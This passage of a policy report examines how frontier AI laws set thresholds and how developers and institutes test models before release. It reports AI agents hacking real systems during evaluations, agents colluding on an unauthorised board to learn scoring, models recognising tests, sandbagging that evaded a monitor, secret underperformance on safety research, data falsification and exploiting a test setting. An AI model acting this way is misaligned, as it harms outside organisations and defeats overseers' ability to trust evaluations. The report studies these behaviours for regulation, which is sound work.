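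That fall in revenue would make no difference under the FRONTIER text, which adds up revenue over the whole period. Birch would need a framework and an annual audit, but with less than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending it would not have to hire a licensed verification organization. Its finances don't affect the EU's presumption of systemic risk, which applies because its model used thirty times the threshold amount of compute. If Birch had used a tenth as much compute, only the EU's rules for advanced models would apply.

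### Modified models and published weights

Fine-tuning another company's model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If a bank fine-tunes Alder-4 to answer customers, it seems excessive to make the bank assess the model's ability to help with pathogens. But if a company retrains Alder-4 on virology papers, or removes its refusals, Alder's original tests no longer describe the modified model.

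SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total compute, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Under that definition, neither the bank nor the virology company would be covered unless it used that much compute itself. The FRONTIER text is less clear about whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes responsible for the total. Kumar and Manning note that European duties could also reach companies that modify models, which would raise the number of regulated models above their forecast.

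Distillation raises a similar problem because a small model trained to imitate a large one's answers acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, Maldonado reports, but the March 2026 amendment dropped them. A lawmaker who wanted to restore that coverage could limit it to distilled models that match the larger model on tests for dangerous capabilities, so that the developer of a small translation model would not need a safety framework.

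Assessment before release matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights. If Alder runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter after release or withdraw the model. Once it posts the weights, anyone can copy them, and Alder can't recall the copies. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, though controls on an outside platform may survive. A sensible test of an open model therefore includes fine-tuning it, as a determined user would.

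The FRONTIER text treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That is a good rule, because a model that is acceptable behind Alder's filters may not be without them. But more demanding tests could discourage developers from publishing weights, which outside researchers use to find flaws.

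### The cost to smaller companies

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a low compute threshold would burden start-ups. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his post saying that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs at about a hundredth of the compute behind leading models, and warned that it could give richer laboratories an advantage.

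Maldonado calls the burden on harmless models a "compliance tax" but does not estimate its size. A fixed cost would take a larger share of a small company's budget. Suppose evaluations, paperwork and an audit cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.5% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI, but about 17% for a start-up that spends $30 million. The start-up might decide not to train the model, and the law would then reduce competition for the established companies it was meant to restrain.

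Sacks is probably exaggerating about Silicon Valley, since even the top of Kumar and Manning's range for 2028 is 306 models worldwide, and one company can release several. But he is right that a compute threshold alone would eventually cover companies with modest budgets. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its tiers solve this. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told Ripon Advance that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models".

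The reply addresses the cost of compliance but not the danger. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law. A reasonable compromise would be to require a cheap screening test for a wider group of models and impose full duties only on developers whose models score worryingly high. The government would have to specify the test, because companies would have a reason to test badly if a low score let them avoid an audit.

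The thresholds also need regular updating. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It must consider whether a company can tell early that the law covers it, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour revenue and compute over direct measures of danger. The department can only recommend changes, while the European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself.

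### Which harms count

American frontier laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. The EU's approach also takes in infrastructure disruption, violations of rights and environmental harm, according to CSIS.

Maldonado prefers the narrower American scope because discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data depend on how people use a system. Alder can't test whether a bank will use Alder-4 to reject loan applicants unfairly, since it hasn't seen the bank's data or instructions. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a 2025 Texas bill on algorithmic discrimination, HB 1709, might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before it posted a job advertisement on social media.

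But a law limited to catastrophes does not cover harms that build up gradually. SB 53 counts only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident. If a chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to hurt themselves in thousands of separate conversations, the deaths could far exceed 50 without counting as a catastrophic risk under the law. The June draft of the federal bill left out the words "single incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, but the July text restored them.

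The duty should cover risks based on whether the developer can find the problem before release, rather than on the number of victims. A lender's bias may appear only in the lender's own system, so a law on lending can deal with it. But a developer can check whether a chatbot tends to flatter, manipulate or endanger its users, because that tendency is part of how the model behaves. The EU code roughly follows this division by including large-scale manipulation among its compulsory risks, while separate rules cover AI in hiring. However, each added category takes testers' time away from weapons and cyberattacks, and American courts may be less willing to uphold compulsory disclosures about politically disputed harms.

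### What it means to know about a risk

Lawmakers can define a "known" risk in at least three ways, and each gives companies different incentives. Suppose Alder-4 has completed six steps of the planning exercise, and an engineer suspects it could complete eight with better prompts, which nobody at Alder has tried.

If the law covers only what Alder actually knows, the company must disclose the six and can stay silent about the eight. An honest company can follow this rule easily, but a prosecutor would need messages or witnesses to prove what the staff knew. The rule also gives Alder a reason to end its tests early and keep suspicions out of writing. Lawmakers would also have to say whose knowledge counts, since an engineer may know something that the managers who sign the report do not.

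A law can instead hold Alder responsible for what a reasonable developer would have found. If competent testers would have tried the better prompts, Alder can't defend itself by saying it didn't try them. SB 53 leans toward this standard in two places. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" one, which can include a risk the company failed to foresee, and it excuses a misleading statement only if it was both honest and reasonable.

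This standard rewards careful testing, but developers have few settled practices to compare themselves with. After a disaster, a court may think a danger was obvious when it wasn't. A company might protect itself by listing every risk, however remote, which would make the serious ones hard to find. Poor testing may also look reasonable if it is the industry norm.

Under a third definition, a company must disclose whatever a set of prescribed tests reveals. Alder would run an official version of the exercise with official prompts and report the score. Readers could compare it with other developers' scores, and Alder would know exactly what it had to do. But Alder would have no legal reason to run any other tests, and it could train the model to look harmless on the official version.

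The definitions work better together. A law could prescribe a minimum set of tests, require reasonable care in any further testing, and make companies disclose any other serious danger their staff discover. If the engineer got a score of eight, Alder would then have to report it, even though the official prompts produced six.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against using dangerous properties to decide whether a law applies, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. A threshold based on compute or spending avoids this problem because a company can't escape the law by remaining ignorant about its model.

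### Release, internal use or training

A duty that begins at release does not protect the public from harm that models cause before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked.

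Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the company intended, but found no attempt to conceal it.

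Anthropic was assessing its own models and METR's investigation was brief, so their explanations of why the models acted as they did are uncertain. The break-ins themselves are not in doubt. None of them depended on a customer using the model, and a report due on the day of release would not have prevented them.

More testing alone would not have prevented them either, because the attacks happened during tests. A law that requires developers to run more cybersecurity evaluations but not to contain the models could even cause more break-ins. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add containment rules to the bill after the Hugging Face attack. A break-in that hurt nobody might not be a reportable incident under SB 53, though it could be under the July FRONTIER text.

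Imposing every duty from the first day of training would create practical problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that a model's capabilities are hardest to determine while it is still learning. A developer may also produce many intermediate versions, and a full report on each would give officials more than they could review. Internal use has no clear starting point, since a few researchers may try a model weeks before the whole company relies on it. SB 53 refers to using a model "extensively" in-house but doesn't define the word. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but that the practical details remain undeveloped.

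Lawmakers could attach different duties to different stages. It makes sense to require security against theft as soon as a model's weights are worth stealing, and containment before any test that lets a model act on a computer network. Developers could be required to assess risks before their staff use the model widely, and to publish a report at release. The EU code is closest to this arrangement because its signatories run lighter tests during development. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk can reach officials months after a company starts using a model internally.

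## How are models tested before release, and what can the tests show?

Developers test what a model can do, how much it helps people, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. These tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. That is a problem for any law that would let a company release a model because it passed them.

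### Five kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures how well a model does a task. The cheapest kind is a set of questions with an answer key, which mostly measures knowledge. In more realistic versions, the model works as an agent and tries, for example, to break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network that security experts build for the purpose. Success shows that the model can do the task under test conditions. How well the result predicts performance on the real task depends on how similar the two are, and a harmless substitute for work on a pathogen can resemble that work only to a limited degree.

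A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Testers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare the results. In Alder's planning exercise, novices completed three more steps with Alder-4 than with a search engine. A question set can't measure this difference, because a model may know a great deal but explain it too badly for a beginner to use.

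Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so testers may recruit few people. Suppose the scores within each of Alder's groups have a standard deviation of two steps, meaning that most people score within two steps of their group's average. With 20 people in each group, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.3 steps. With five in each group, the range would be about 0.1 to 5.9, so the model might be almost useless to a novice or extremely helpful. Volunteers may also try less hard than someone who wants a weapon.

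In expert red-teaming, specialists look for dangers that a fixed test would miss, changing their approach as they learn how the model responds. Any serious flaw they find is real, even if the model scored well on other tests. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends largely on how skilled they were and how long they had.

Tests of safeguards assume that the model has a given capability and measure whether a user can get at it. Testers try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also check that the safeguards allow legitimate work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The safeguarded GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%,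 so some of the gain in safety came with more refusals of biologists' ordinary questions.

Tests of a model's own conduct measure what it does when the user has not asked for harm. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July, OpenAI took some of the evaluation's hardest problems and added a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never attacked it.

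### GPT-6 Astra, from threat model to release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention.

The assessment begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and what obstacles they face. OpenAI reasoned that a novice's main obstacle is laboratory skill, especially the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down. A novice would probably need repeated help working out why experiments failed. The company therefore gave Astra four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compared its scores with thresholds based on experts' performance.

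| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The virology questions are hard, and 36 virologists averaged only 22.1% on them, which is below the 31% threshold. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reached. For the test of unwritten knowledge, it used the score that experts would get by always choosing their group's most common answer.

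Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. On the test of unwritten knowledge, Astra refused so many questions that its raw score fell below the threshold. It passed only in the last column, where OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. This scoring is cautious because it assumes that Astra knew the answer to every question it refused.

The reasoning still has a gap, because the thresholds compare the model with experts while the threat model concerns novices. An uplift study would directly test how much the model helps novices, and OpenAI writes that further laboratory studies of this kind may change its conclusion.

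For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, and Astra reached none of the thresholds. It came closest in predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. It scored 0.40 against 0.60 on the effects of mutations in a human protein, and 0.45 against 0.75 on which mammals' cells three bat coronaviruses could enter. On a test about how viruses and bacteria evolve together, where a lower score is better, its best result was 12.58 against a threshold of 9.40.

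If a model lacks a skill that an attack requires, it can't carry out the attack. A test can establish this only if it measures that skill and its threshold is set correctly. OpenAI says three such thresholds are difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

#### The first Critical rating

The cybersecurity assessment had a different result. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

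Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI treated the score with caution because the model might have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI built another set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two unreported flaws.

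OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and operating system in a laboratory, with up to 64 copies working together. The experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections and asked Astra to try the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

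An outside test by itself might have led to a lower rating. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, Elite, which had only seven.

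The two sets of results are compatible, since the targets and conditions differed. If a model has broken into one hardened browser, its failures against other targets don't disprove that ability. But the published evidence covers one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI still had to judge whether that amounted to "many" critical systems.

#### The decision to release

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not prohibit release. Preliminary tests had already led the company to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in August, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and was scaling up its tests of safeguards and security.

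In those tests, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests that attackers had disguised with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure covers the model alone, but OpenAI also added monitoring systems that can block an answer or stop an agent, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the whole system without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

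OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The published reasoning is fairly easy to follow up to the Critical rating, but no published rule makes a refusal rate of 91.5% sufficient, so different leaders could have delayed the release on the same results.

### The UK institute's hardest network

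Three months later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested Astra and its successor on a much larger target. The target, a cyber range called Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike the institute's earlier, easier range, The Last Ones, it has no planted route for an attacker to find, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

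*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which a company's corporate, management and research computers belong to separate systems, each with its own accounts. Automated software protects individual machines, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The model starts on a computer that can reach the network but has no account there. It has to recover a scrambled version of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research computers. The testers gave the model only that objective.

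EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models devised new techniques, ran experiments to test their ideas, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

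Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. One of Windows' security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could skip breaking into its outward-facing computers.

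The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. The test may also have understated the models' abilities, since Zorz reports AISI's view that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the results. The test was not an uplift study, because it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The test shows that both models can get through a hardened network on their own when no one is actively defending it. This ability is close to the second definition of Critical in OpenAI's framework, and testers outside the company demonstrated it.

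### Why finding nothing proves less

OpenAI's honeypot test recorded no attacks by Astra. AISI tested the same model in a different simulation, where it had to solve very hard hacking problems and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into other people's open-source software. It still did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

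Both tests measured the same kind of conduct before the same release. The honeypot result was accurate, but OpenAI acknowledged that it covered only two planted targets. A single success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may be due to either the model or the test.

#### Too little effort

Poor elicitation is the most common reason to doubt a low score. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more ability. In its browser test, Astra took 29 hours to succeed for the first time, so a tester who stopped after a day would have reported that it failed.

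Token limits have a similar effect. Tokens are the words or parts of words that models read and write, and testers often cap the number a model may use. In February 2026, AISI used tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to estimate how fast hacking ability was growing, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. The February limit would have stopped a typical run about 3% of the way through, so the model that won every time might have appeared harmless.

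Testers may also have an out-of-date version of the model. AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version solved it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference. But the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

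#### Too little time or access

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. On two of those days it had fast access and could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Apollo told OpenAI that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

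AISI also ran short of time before Astra's release. It measured abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but it could not finish testing whether Astra would evade monitoring while working as an agent.

Testers' access can matter as much as the time they have. The four outside organisations that looked for jailbreaks could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which is more than a customer could see. OpenAI's own automated attackers could often also read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal rules. These attackers found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and the company then tried to fix them. The two groups may have applied different standards, but outside testers who find no jailbreaks may have missed them because they had less access.

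#### Tests that every model passes

A test becomes saturated when nearly every new model gets close to the maximum score. Testers can no longer use it to tell a slightly better model from a far more dangerous one. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify High hacking ability because they were saturated, and is considering retiring two of its four High biology tests. Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning setting.

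Replacing a test takes time, and models may soon pass the new one too. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cybersecurity test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built harder tests, and in December it reported that two models had beaten the hardest, Zero Energy. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

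Setting the threshold for a new test also involves more guesswork. Testers know how older models scored on the old test and what those models later did in real use, but they have no such history for the replacement.

#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it identifies the situation as a possible test. Apollo searched Astra's chain of thought for references to being tested and found them in 41.1% of samples at the model's second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%.

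OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. Astra still showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% when the earlier models first did the tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still received fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. That is reassuring, but the models may have suspected a test in other tasks without writing it down.

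Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's attacks. If the model attacked only because it recognised the simulation, it might behave well on the real internet. But in the summer, Anthropic's models attacked real organisations after discounting evidence that the organisations were real.

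#### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately giving wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model, acting as a monitor, read Astra's reasoning to look for the deception. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

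OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, meaning deliberately underperform on tests without revealing it, the company would probably not catch it reliably. The experiment doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instructions, but it makes low scores harder to trust, because testers could previously check whether a model was trying by reading its reasoning.

Before release, AISI looked for signs that Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being told to, and found none. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had secretly done worse work on some safety research tasks.

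#### When a positive result misleads

Positive results can be wrong too, though testers can usually find the reasons by reading the transcripts. Astra's perfect ExploitBench score probably came partly from memory. In one of OpenAI's old biology tests, the model had to pick the protein that worked from five candidates without being told that only one did. Some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

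### What 300 clean trials prove

Tests can miss rare failures, however good the elicitation. Suppose testers run 300 independent trials in which Alder-4 could do something forbidden, and it never does. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)^300. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about once in 20 attempts. Statisticians usually reject a possibility only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. By that standard, called 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Alder-4 could therefore pass the test and still fail about 10,000 times in a million similar uses.

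If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that testers can't rule out is about 3 divided by *n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, three million runs would cost about $500 million.

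Apollo's work on Astra shows how easily a small test can miss a problem. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17%. A test of only 300 runs would have had about a 60% chance of finding no falsification at all. Yet at a rate of 0.17%, a million uses would produce 1,700 cases.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are really ten prompts with minor changes in wording, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 25%. The trials must also resemble real use. In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, none of the 54,218 runs set off the most serious category of alarm. By the rule of three, the true rate of such alarms is below about 55 in a million. That estimate applies only to similar coding tasks and to misconduct that the monitor can detect.

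Attackers can raise their chance of success by trying repeatedly. If a jailbreak works 1% of the time, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan, a company that tests models' resistance to attack, tested repeated attacks that hid malicious instructions in material an agent reads. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

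Showing that a behaviour is common takes far fewer trials. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 trials, which is enough to conclude, with the same 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions.

### What this means for a legal pass mark

A law that required "no failures" would mean very little unless it also set the number of trials. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 30 trials without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. The law would also have to count every attempt at the test. If a developer could repeat the 300-trial test without disclosing failed attempts, it would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts, without making the model any safer.

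A strict rule would reject some good models as well. If Alder-4 failed once in 1,000 uses, it would have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Lawmakers could allow a few failures and require more trials, which would reduce both kinds of mistake but cost more. They would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because one wrong answer in 1,000 may be fine for a translation tool but dangerous for a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

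Tests of dangerous capabilities have a different problem: Alder would be more likely to stay within a five-step limit if its testers made little effort. The law would therefore have to set a minimum budget as well as the task and the tools. AISI's hardest range also shows that a test might become saturated within months, much faster than most legislatures work.

These problems suggest that a test score should trigger duties rather than serve as a licence. If Alder-4 completes more than five steps, the law could require stronger safeguards, outside testing or a delay, since the danger is reasonably clear. If it completes fewer, the law should not let Alder treat the result as proof of safety or use it to escape other duties. A regulator could still set a pass mark for safeguards, such as a minimum refusal rate on a large, secret set of jailbreaks. But meeting it would show only that the safeguards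 kept failures within a set limit on those attacks, which is less than most people would understand by "passed".

### Deciding on imperfect evidence

Weak evidence can still change a decision. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that Alder-4 is dangerous, and they have a mediocre test that flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the test flags Alder-4, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 64%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 8%. Neither result is proof, but it would be odd to respond to both in the same way. Even an 8% chance might justify a cheap safeguard, though not a ban.

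OpenAI's early tests of Astra could not establish in August that the model was Critical, but the company strengthened its safeguards anyway and delayed some of the work. The tests also uncovered flaws in widely used software, which OpenAI and Irregular reported so that the software's makers could fix them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result.

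Comparisons between models are often more reliable than absolute scores. For example, Zero Energy's router mistake helped every model that AISI tested, so it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6.2 Astra never did. Comparisons of how models behave are less reliable, since a newer model may seem to behave better partly because it more often recognises that it is being tested.

The strongest argument against relying on pre-release tests is that finding no failures can make people careless. If a company publishes "no failures observed", readers may conclude that the model is safe. Reporting the number of trials, the budget and the time allowed for testing would reduce that danger.

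Developers can also allow for uncertainty when they decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical risk, which concerns new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, and kept its existing biological safeguards.

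## Who could set the testing standards, and how?

Testing standards for frontier models can come from the developers, a government agency, a negotiated code, a formal standards body, or private assessors licensed by the government. The quickest routes depend heavily on the companies, and the more independent ones are slow or short of specialists. The hardest part of writing any standard is deciding how much risk is acceptable, which existing technical guidance mostly does not address.

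### What a usable standard has to fix

If a law required only that Alder test Alder-4 for biological risk, the company would still have to make eight decisions, any of which could change the result. A complete rule for Alder's planning exercise might settle them as follows, using invented figures.

| Decision | Possible rule for Alder's exercise |
|---|---|
| Threat | A novice trying to make a known pathogen |
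| Task | A secret ten-step plan, rewritten every year |
| Elicitation effort | At least 20 business days, with experienced testers and a stated computing budget |
| Safeguards | Off when measuring ability, then on when measuring protection |
| Human baseline | 20 novices with a search engine |
| Threshold | No more than five steps on average with the model |
| Uncertainty | The upper end of the 95% range must also be five or below |
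| Repeat tests | After retraining on biology, adding new tools or publishing the weights |

The right test task depends on the threat. A trained virologist can already plan an experiment, so testers would learn little from an exercise for novices about whether Alder-4 helps her.

How a standard treats uncertainty can matter as much as the threshold it sets. Suppose 20 novices use the model and their scores have a standard deviation of two steps. The 95% range then extends about 0.9 steps on either side of the average. A model that averages 4.8 steps passes if only the average counts, but its range runs from 3.9 to 5.7, so the top is over the limit of five. Under the rule in the table, Alder would have to bring the average down to about 4.1. If a regulator wrote only "five steps", Alder could dispute whether the limit applied to the average or to the top of the range.

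### What the official guidance covers

The most detailed international advice is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network warns testers not to refine their prompts on the questions that produce the final score, because this would make the model look better than it is. As a starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, using 70% to 80% of the set to improve the prompts, and keeping the other 20% to 30% unseen until the end.

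Reserving questions for the final test makes the score less precise. If Alder has 200 questions and keeps 50 for the final test, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Using all 200 would reduce the margin to about 6 points, but the score might be inflated. Writing more questions would help, but in biology that takes scarce experts.

The network also asks testers to record whether safeguards were on and which company was running the model, because the same model can perform differently on different providers' systems. Testers should check automatic graders against human judgement and read transcripts for signs of cheating. The document mainly covers automatically graded tests of ability. It leaves out uplift studies, red-teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and how to interpret results. It could help Alder write and grade a set of biology questions, but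 it would not help Alder decide what score is too high.

NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is gradually filling some of the gaps. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, with much the same scope as the network's advice. In AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) offer a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They illustrate it with 22 models on three benchmarks, according to NIST. Better statistics make it easier to tell whether one model is more capable than another or scored higher by chance.

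NIST's guidance on uplift studies, such as Alder's exercise, is still a draft and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. All this guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that a single run is not enough. It reports more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models, with five runs of each task, and finds that reliability improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make a model fail. The comment is mainly concerned with products that fail their users, but inconsistency also means that a single test can miss a dangerous ability. A model that completes a task 30% of the time will probably fail a single test, yet someone who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. A standard for dangerous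 abilities therefore has to specify whether the average or the best attempt counts.

National institutes also learn by testing models together. The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and showed that small differences in method could affect the results. If government testers have this problem when they cooperate, two companies testing separately will have it too.

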